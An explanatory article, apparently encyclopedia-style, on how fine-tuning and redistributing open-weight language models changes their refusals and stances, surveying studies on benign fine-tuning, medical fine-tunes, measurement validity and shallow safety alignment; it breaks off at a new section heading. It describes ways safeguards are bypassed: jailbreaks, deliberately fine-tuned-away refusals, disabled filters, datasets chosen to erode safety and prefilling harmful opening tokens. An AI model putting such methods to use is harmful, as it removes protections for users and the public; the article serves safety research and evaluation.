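# Value drift in fine-tuned and redistributed AI models

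## What does it mean for a model's values to drift?

Value drift is a change in a language model's refusals, stances or general dispositions between the version its developer released and a copy that someone has since altered. Many developers publish their models as files, which anyone can download, train further on their own examples and redistribute. The altered copy may comply with requests that the original refused, or take a side where the original took none. Such changes are sometimes the purpose of the training, but they can also happen without the knowledge of the person who did it.

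Research on drift uses "values" loosely to mean observable behaviour, that is, the text a model produces in response to a given input. If one model explains how to forge a prescription and another declines, their values differ in this sense. The difference doesn't show whether either model believes anything, minds about forgery or has any inner experience. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) treats values as the positions behind a model's answers to questions of judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, rather than questions of fact, such as its current immigration rate. It measures those positions only through the answers.

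### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights set how strongly each unit in a network acts on the units in the next layer. The program computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces a refusal through the same arithmetic as any other answer, and it contains no separate list of forbidden topics that a developer could lock.

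Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting pretrained model continues text fluently, but developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

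That comes with alignment training, which needs far less computing power. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, including polite refusals. In the next stage, preference optimisation, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. One common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), first trains a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

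A base model is a model that other people adapt, and a derivative is what they make from it. The base model has usually been through alignment training already. However, the *International AI Safety Report* and Bhatia and colleagues both use "base model" for the pretrained model, so the term can mean a model that refuses some requests or one that doesn't.

### Release and recall

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can change them quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People download that model more than 3 million times a month. If it had shown the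 same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it but could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional". A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real obstacle for casual users but a weak one for determined users, who can find a copy elsewhere. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), copies outlast the original because other accounts compress the model, repackage it and post it again. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

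Fine-tuning writes a new file and leaves the original unchanged, so the base model does not drift. Anyone unhappy with a derivative can go back to the model it came from, provided they know which one that was.

### What fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt $x_i$ with a target answer $y_i$, and the training looks for weights $\theta$ that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

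$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the target answer after the prompt. The loss is therefore the average negative log-probability of the target answers. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. (A real answer has many tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, so the actual figures are much smaller and the losses larger.)

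The sum includes only the new examples, so it has no term that rewards keeping old behaviour. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on 5,000 questions about billing codes. None of them is a request for a nerve-agent recipe, so how the model would respond to that request doesn't affect the loss. Two sets of weights that give the billing answers the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one model still refuses to provide the recipe and the other writes it out.

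Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a model's refusals. Training starts from the base model's weights and is often brief, so the refusals may remain largely intact even though the training objective does nothing to preserve them.

Developers' own alignment training often does include a safeguard of this kind. The PPO objective, as Bhatia and colleagues write it, has two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

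The first part favours answers with a high reward $r$. The second part, weighted by $\beta$, penalises distance between the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and equals zero when they match. The plain fine-tuning loss has no such penalty.

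Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, add one. Their name for unintended change outside the task that somebody is training for is "off-target drift", and they measure it as the average divergence between the base model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers over a set of reference prompts $\mathcal{R}$:

$$D_{\mathcal{R}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{R}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

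The method then selects training examples that improve performance on the new task as much as possible while keeping an approximation of $D_{\mathcal{R}}$ under a fixed limit. This explicitly requires the model to preserve old behaviour, but only behaviour that the reference prompts bring out. Its response to a request about a nerve agent, for example, is covered only if someone thought to include a prompt that elicits it.

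Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Most hobbyists and many companies use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the adapted matrix is $W = W_0 + BA$. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, and together they hold about 98,000. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model and departs from it as training proceeds. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can keep this small file, called the adapter, separate from the base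 model and swap it for another, or can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, which produces a derivative with the same size and shape as its parent.

People also make derivatives in other ways. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, usually with no further training. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on smaller machines.

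### What changes, and whether anyone meant it to

Refusals are the easiest behaviour to check, because a model usually either helps with a harmful request or does not. Stances are the positions a model takes on contested questions such as abortion or immigration, which Bhatia and colleagues sort into support, neutral and oppose. General character is harder to assess, and covers dispositions that show up across many tasks, such as honesty, flattery or a readiness to do harm. Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* gives an example of a change in character. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that handles text and images, on harmful examples from a narrow domain, and harmful behaviour then appeared in unrelated tasks. They used a LoRA adapter, so an adapter's small file size does not guarantee a small effect, although the misbehaviour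 did grow with the adapter's rank.

Testing one of these reveals little about the others. For example, a model might still refuse every request it used to refuse, yet come to favour one side of the immigration debate.

Some failures look like drift but leave the model's weights unchanged. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a refusal, and it works on the model as released. Companies also run filters alongside their models to screen requests and answers, and Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight model can simply turn these off. Jailbreaks and disabled filters may lead to the same harm as drift, but neither changes the model's own dispositions.

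Drift can be accidental. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour even when the data contain nothing harmful, and that most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of this. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, an analysis of 100 models, notes that safety assessments typically cover only the base model, on the unstated assumption that its safety carries over to models built from it.

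Accidental change need not make a model worse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with the models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The paper suggests that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety by design rather than as a by-product, so UltraMedical's improvement may not have been entirely accidental.

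Some people remove safeguards on purpose. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them. In their list of risks, Tse and colleagues classify deliberate removal as misuse and accidental erosion as an accident. The distinction makes practical sense because a warning and a good test may be enough for a careless developer, but they won't stop someone who wants the refusals gone.

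In replacement, the person doing the training wants the model to have values, but different ones from those it came with. Bhatia and colleagues did this under controlled conditions. In ordinary preference data, they found that the preferred and rejected answers mostly take similar positions, so training on them barely changes a model's stances. When they built synthetic data in which the two answers took clearly different positions, preference optimisation changed the stances by an amount that depended on the algorithm. A church could use the same technique to make a model teach its doctrine, or a government could use it to make one repeat its official positions. Measuring the size of the change cannot settle whether it is damage or repair, because that depends on what one thinks of the old and new values.

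### Counting unsafe answers

The usual measure of drift in refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in a way judged unsafe. The judge may be a person, another language model or a crude search for set phrases.

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a base model on 100 harmful requests and gets 4 unsafe answers, an attack success rate of 4%. It then fine-tunes the model on its customer-service transcripts and repeats the test. The rate is now 31%, a rise of 27 percentage points and nearly eight times the original. With 100 requests, a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a rise from 4% to 7% easily could be.

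The comparison holds only if everything except the weights stayed the same, including the requests, the judge, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't meet this kind of condition. Their cases concern attacks by prompting, but the argument also applies to retraining.

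The counting rule also affects the measured rate. Some testers take one answer per request, while others draw many and score the worst. Suppose the base model in the invented example has an independent 4% chance of giving an unsafe answer each time a request is tried. If the tester tries each request ten times and counts a success when at least one answer is unsafe, the expected success rate is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. That is larger than the entire apparent drift, even though the base model has not been modified.

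Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most of these studies equate safety with refusal, so a low compliance rate doesn't show that a model has good judgement. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%, but it wouldn't help a nurse who asked for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

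## Does ordinary fine-tuning weaken a model's safety?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests, even though nobody intended that. Some derivatives, however, turn out safer than the models they came from. Researchers have studied the effect since 2023 and still disagree about how large it is and how well the usual tests measure it.

### Early experiments

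In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning made both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat less safe. The developers had already trained these models to refuse harmful requests. To imitate a customer who simply wants a more useful model, the researchers fine-tuned each one for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

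After fine-tuning, the models' safety was consistently weaker on requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other kinds of harm, so a test that concentrated on violence could understate the change. The size of the loss also depended on the training settings, and Qi and colleagues warn that a reckless choice of settings can cause an unintended safety breach. They also describe how an attacker could search for the harmless dataset that weakens safety the most and train on it. A company that screens its customers' training data for harmful text would not flag such a dataset.

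OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it let customers fine-tune the model on its own servers. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the other companies that offered or had announced such a service. The brief called these features "fundamentally at odds" with the models' guardrails. It was responding to the idea that a model should not count as high-risk if its provider has trained it to decline high-risk instructions. That reasoning fails if a customer's harmless data can undo that training.

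*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, from 2024, examined toxic language rather than refusals. The two are different, since a model can politely explain how to make a weapon. The researchers ran three experiments on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi models. They first compared how far each developer's own instruction training had reduced toxic output. They then used low-rank adaptation to train the developers' finished models a little further on a dataset with no adversarial content, which changed the toxicity results significantly across the models. They also looked at models that community contributors had tuned and published, which later research examined on a much larger scale.

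### One hundred models

The broadest evidence so far comes from *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, which Emaan Bilal Khan, Amy Winecoff, Miranda Bogen and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in April 2026. They studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, as well as controlled adaptations of open models, which they tested alongside the originals.

Each part of this sample makes up for a weakness in the other. A medical model already in use is good evidence about what a hospital might download. But its makers may have mixed safety examples into the medical data, started from an unusual version of the base model, or changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what caused any difference. In a controlled adaptation, the researchers know the starting point and the data, so they can attribute a change to the training with more confidence, but nobody may ever use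 a model quite like it.

Khan and colleagues tested these models on general safety benchmarks and domain-specific benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers). They describe the changes as "large, heterogeneous, and often contradictory". The changes were contradictory in that the same model frequently improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. For many of these models, whether fine-tuning made them safer or less safe therefore depends on the test.

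For example, suppose a law firm trains a general assistant on contracts and case summaries. The model then refuses slightly more requests for weapons instructions, perhaps because its new style is formal and cautious. It also becomes more willing to draft a letter that frightens a tenant by misstating the law, because it has practised writing stern letters. A general safety benchmark would accurately record an improvement and a legal one would accurately record a decline, so if the firm ran only the general benchmark, it would conclude that its model had become safer.

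Two papers can reach opposite conclusions about whether medical fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, without either being wrong, if one tests whether the model gives weapons instructions and the other tests whether it gives overdose advice.

Safety assessments usually stop at the base model. Khan and colleagues argue that without a new evaluation in the setting where people will use the derivative, failures can go unnoticed both inside and outside its domain. Failures outside the domain are easy to overlook because a hospital, for example, has more reason to check its model's medical answers than its answers about explosives.

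### Medical models and their parents

Medicine offers the most detailed comparisons, because many groups publish medical versions of general models. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these with the models they were made from. The benchmark is in Japanese and draws on 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines on topics such as informed consent and end-of-life care. Five language models wrote questions that would violate each guideline, and the researchers kept a question only if at least two of five other models refused to answer it. Four of the question-writing models then turned the questions into conversations that gradually become harmful, each using one of seven strategies for getting around refusals. The final test has 2,345 three-turn conversations. Two models rate every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the score is the average of their ratings.

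Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical fine-tune of it, scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the general model scored 6.40 and the medical one 4.85. The medical models were still weak when tested in English, so the use of Japanese doesn't explain their weakness.

Because the larger model lost more, Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning itself does damage and that small size is not to blame. That is reasonable for these models, but two pairs are too few to show that larger models generally lose more. The test is also deliberately hostile, since it measures how well a model resists someone who keeps pushing, and the researchers acknowledge that few clinical conversations are like that.

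Another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on all six clinically important properties tested in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026). They include extracting the relevant facts from a noisy account, coping with contradictory information and treating demographic groups alike. A count of refused requests would not reveal any of these declines. The paper's explanation for the loss of fairness is that curated medical text may concentrate the demographic biases already present in clinical records.

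*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. Its benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 dangerous medical questions, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. About 40% of the questions present the request as professional or forensic work, such as material for a toxicology report. A language model judges the answers and marks one as unsafe if it contains any unsafe medical content, even partial or hedged. A stricter count includes only answers with concrete steps that someone could follow.

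Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general assistant, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions, compared with 61.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. On the stricter count, the figures were 1.5% and 47.5%. UltraMedical's unsafe rate was 92.7% in the category that covers organ harvesting and anaesthesia on live victims.

Li and colleagues attribute this gap to fine-tuning, but whether that is right depends on which model was fine-tuned. Meta publishes Llama-3.1-8B as a pretrained model and as an instruct model that has gone through alignment training, and developers can build a medical model on either. A medical model built on the pretrained version never had the instruct model's refusals, so fine-tuning could not have removed them.

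Whether Aloe-Beta, another medical model in the test, looks safer or less safe after fine-tuning depends on the model it is compared with. Its unsafe rate of 23.9% is 35.8 points lower than the pretrained model's (59.7%) but 22.3 points higher than the instruct model's.

| Medical model (8 billion parameters) | Unsafe answers | Compared with the instruct model (1.6%) | Compared with the pretrained model (59.7%) |
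|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 59.6 points worse | 1.5 points worse |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 22.3 points worse | 35.8 points better |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 3.2 points worse | 54.9 points better |

UltraMedical's rate is almost the same as the pretrained model's. If its makers started from that model, their training hardly affected its safety, but if they started from the instruct model, their training removed nearly all the safety that Meta had added. The name of the last model in the table identifies its starting point, and that model lost only 3.2 points. Medical data alone evidently doesn't always cause a collapse in safety, and Li and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters as well.

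The size of the gap also depends on how safe the reference model is. Aloe-Beta's sister model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, has an unsafe rate of 22.6%, very close to Aloe-Beta's own. But its reference, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 20.7% of the questions, so the sister model looks only 1.9 points worse. Fine-tuning therefore appears to have weakened the two medical models' safety by very different amounts, even though they are about equally unsafe.

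Someone choosing between UltraMedical and Meta's general assistant needs to know that UltraMedical gives far more unsafe answers, whatever the reason. The starting point matters for the separate question of whether fine-tuning caused the difference. That question is easier to settle when researchers do the training themselves, as in *SafeTune* (2026), where training a clinical assistant on 8,000 patient–doctor consultations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5% but barely changed its medical accuracy.

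A larger set of medical models showed no clear average effect. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Mahiro Nakao and Kazuhiro Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an alarm or give one patient another's medication. It had to reply to each with a robot command or a refusal. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.451, which means that if medical fine-tuning made no difference on average, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time.

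Individual models can change even when the average change is near zero, since gains in half of them can offset losses in the other half. Many of the models also had little safety to lose. Among all the open-weight models Nakao and Takemoto tested, the median model violated medical ethics in response to 72.8% of the instructions.

### Languages, customer records and training settings

The effect of a harmless dataset on a model's safety can depend on the dataset's language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes the results of fine-tuning Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on benign data translated across nine languages. The training language and the test language both strongly affected safety. In some settings, the models complied with adversarial requests four times as often as before fine-tuning.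 These changes did not track general ability, so a developer who tests only general ability would miss them.

A company that fine-tunes a model on Portuguese documents and then runs an English safety test could easily miss a decline in the model's safety. A thorough check that pairs each of nine training languages with each of nine test languages takes 81 evaluations per base model, and few adopters will run them.

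*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* examines fine-tuning on messages between customers and support staff, which many businesses already have. The researchers fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages about bookings. One version of the data had no personal information, another kept it, and a third kept it and also swapped the speakers' roles. The researchers then tested the models with SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse.

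Strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% in the base models, which was already low, to single digits after fine-tuning. They fell most when the data contained personal information. Removing names and telephone numbers, which companies have good privacy reasons to do anyway, seems to have limited the loss of refusals in these experiments without preventing it. The researchers also asked the models philosophical questions, to look for the wider change in character that research on emergent misalignment investigates.

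Other studies report smaller losses. *SafeGene* (2026) covers five model families, four ordinary tasks and three safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning often raised the attack success rate, and one reported average rose from 32.21% to 39.91%, while accuracy on the new tasks reached about 90%. The paper mainly proposes a repair, and researchers testing a repair need some damage to fix, so they may favour settings where the damage is easy to see.

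Poor training settings could explain much of what these studies found. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, reject the common belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety. They point to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, the batch size (the number of examples used for each update), and the total number of updates. They lowered the rate of unsafe responses from an initial 16% by choosing these settings properly.

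The loss of safety may depend on the training settings as well as the data, so different settings might make fine-tuning on Alpaca or a set of booking messages less harmful. But this is little help to ordinary users, who choose settings for how well the model learns the new task. With a high learning rate, the model may learn billing codes quickly but also become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

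### How far to trust the measurements

Fraser and colleagues examined how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned two base models on two datasets and evaluated 150 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. They varied the number of epochs, the temperature at which the model generates its answers, and the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the order of the examples. Changing only the seed produces slightly different weights, ideally with nearly the same safety. Fraser and colleagues report "surprising variance" in safety after changes that seem trivial.

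A longer test doesn't cure this. Suppose that the true unsafe rate varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, around an average of $p$. Someone who trains one model and tests it on $n$ questions gets an estimate of $p$ with a variance of roughly

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Asking more questions shrinks only the second term. If, for illustration, $\sigma$ were 5 percentage points and $p$ were 20%, the standard error (the square root of this variance) would be about 5.2 points with 1,000 questions and 5.0 with 4,000. Training four models with different seeds and asking each one 1,000 questions would reduce the standard error of the average to about 2.6 points. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend several rounds of fine-tuning, generation and evaluation, though they concede that this takes a lot of computing.

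Most of the medical comparisons rest on a single published checkpoint of each model. This shows how that checkpoint behaves, which is what a hospital needs to know before installing it. It is weaker evidence about medical fine-tuning in general, because another run of the same recipe might have produced a model that behaves differently. Nakao and Takemoto also set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to make their results reproducible, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose another value and may get less safe answers than those in the test.

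*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can also respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges do not classify reliably. For example, a model trained on arithmetic problems might answer a request for bomb-making instructions with half a sentence about explosives followed by a number. A judge that searches for phrases like "I cannot help" would count this as unsafe because the model didn't refuse. A judge that checks whether the answer would help someone build a bomb would count it as safe. Neither label shows that the training has damaged the model's ability to answer.

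They propose tying fine-tuning to a specific capability goal and measuring capability together with safety. People adapt models for a purpose, and without such a goal the choice of epochs and learning rate is arbitrary. A researcher could train a model until its output is incoherent and report a loss of safety, but that result wouldn't be useful for understanding the models people deploy. Even with this precaution, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the benchmark and the evaluator.

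Judge models' scores can differ on ordinary answers too. In the Japanese benchmark, the correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.64 across 154,770 individual answers, but 0.975 across the average scores of the 22 models tested. Scattered errors cancel out in an average, so a ranking of models can be sound even when many of the individual scores behind it are wrong. Averaging does not remove errors that both judges make in the same direction, such as scoring one model's garbled answers as compliance.

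The benchmarks conflict most clearly on UltraMedical. It gives far more unsafe answers than Meta's instruct model on MedHarm, yet it was consistently safer than its general counterparts in the robot simulation. MedHarm's questions call for medical knowledge in prose, and a model that has learned to give full medical answers can reveal more harmful detail. In the robot test, by contrast, the model receives blunt orders and must reply in a rigid command format.

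A model that handles this format badly might look safe because it never issues a working command. Nakao and Takemoto gave each model harmless versions of the same instructions to catch models that refuse everything, but they counted only explicit refusals, so this check could have missed muddled plans. Alternatively, UltraMedical may really be more careful with a robot than with a pharmacology question. Its two scores can't show which explanation is right, and neither would reliably predict its behavior in a third setting.

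A study's average also depends on which models it includes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines 14 public models from two small families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. It deliberately includes some whose makers trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals, and its averages count a pretrained model among the fine-tuned ones. The averages therefore don't measure how much benign fine-tuning weakens safety, though the selection makes sense for a study of which models a company might download from a public site and how to patch them.

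These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A loss of a few points on one benchmark, from one training run, could easily be noise, but a fall in strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits across several models is much harder to explain that way. Together, the studies support the claim that benign fine-tuning commonly changes a model's safety. They don't support a general rule about whether safety improves or worsens, and knowing that a dataset is harmless is not enough to predict which will happen.

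The contradictory results that Khan and colleagues report may mean that the models became safer in some respects and less safe in others, or that some of the benchmarks measure safety poorly. Both are probably true to some extent. If the changes are real, testing the base model doesn't establish how safe the fine-tuned one is. If the benchmarks are poor, the base model's good score was weak evidence even for the base model. Either way, a hospital or law firm has to test the fine-tuned model itself, in the language and on the tasks for which its staff will use it.

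## Why can harmless training data weaken refusals?

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning has no term that preserves refusals. It also has none that preserves a model's knowledge of chemistry or French, yet that knowledge usually survives much better. An explanation has to account for this difference, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 extra safety examples, after which it complied with none of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Its compliance rate on the harmful requests rose to 85.7%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%.

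Several explanations compete. More than one could be right, since some describe the text a model produces and others describe its weights.

### The opening words of a refusal

Suppose $h$ is a harmful answer to a request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Alignment training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model then opens with "I cannot" instead of $h_1$, but if something does get it past that opening, it continues much as the pretrained model would. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. (Qi also led the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2.)

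The researchers found evidence that the first few words of an answer make most of the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it went on to produce harmful text 42.1% of the time.

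Developers' usual training methods could easily make refusals depend on an answer's opening words. People who write example refusals don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then stop, so their examples include no answers that recover from a bad start. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once those answers reliably open with a refusal, training rarely affects what the model would write after a different opening.

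If refusals are shallow, fine-tuning can remove them by changing the probabilities of a few tokens. Training on Alpaca could do this by accident, because nearly all of its answers start by complying. To test the idea, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens of each answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the penalty it reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. On a database-query task, the rate was 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it.

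This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but it doesn't fully isolate their effect. When the team trained on harmful examples, the first tokens also produced the largest gradients (a gradient is the direction and size of the weight change for an example). Restraining those tokens may therefore shrink the whole update, which would help under most of the other explanations too. Google's Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7% of its answers, so its refusals looked at least as shallow as Llama's, yet ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless tasks never raised its attack success rate above 2.9%. Shallow refusals may be easy to lose, but something else must determine whether a given dataset removes them.

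### A pull towards the pretraining data

Pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned from the larger dataset, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a high probability can encode a text in fewer bits, so training a model on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. A compressor with limited capacity does best overall by fitting the largest dataset well. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a much smaller one $D_2$ (alignment) and a still smaller addition $D_3$ (fine-tuning). They derive that as $D_3$ grows, the model's fit to the other two changes at rates in inverse proportion to their sizes:

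$$\frac{\text{change in fit to } D_2}{\text{change in fit to } D_1} \sim \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little fine-tuning would disturb the alignment roughly 10,000 times as much as it disturbed what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

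The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence. By the time a hospital fine-tunes a model, the pretraining text is no longer part of the loss. It can affect the model only through the weights it has already shaped, and the theorem doesn't describe that effect. The derivation also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

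They looked for elasticity in two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and earlier copies on later ones' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The lower loss might also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers. In the second, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, then levelled off. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

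Those later examples were unsafe, so the experiment shows how quickly harmful data can undo alignment but is weak evidence about harmless data. Guo and colleagues' results allow a rough check. If more safety training meant a stronger rebound, the models with the most of it should have had the highest attack success rates after training on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama-3.1's rate was 75.4% with no extra safety training, 85.7% with 256 extra safety examples and 59.6% with about 10,000. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also rose and then fell, at 63.6%, 72.4% and 67.5%. Neither model was most vulnerable after the most safety training, though these figures measure only where the models ended up and not how quickly they changed.

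Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested elasticity on harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on subsets of Dolly, a public instruction dataset also used in Qi's 2023 experiments, and measured how far the fine-tuned models were from their pretrained and aligned versions. Examples with large gradients moved both models closer to their pretrained versions than examples with moderate gradients did, but neither model returned fully. After training on the large-gradient examples, Llama-3.1-8B was still closer to its aligned version (a divergence of 0.14) than to its pretrained version (0.51), while Qwen2.5-7B was closer to its pretrained version (0.14) than to its aligned version (0.25). The gradients also pointed slightly towards the pretrained weights, but only in the last layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41.

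### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

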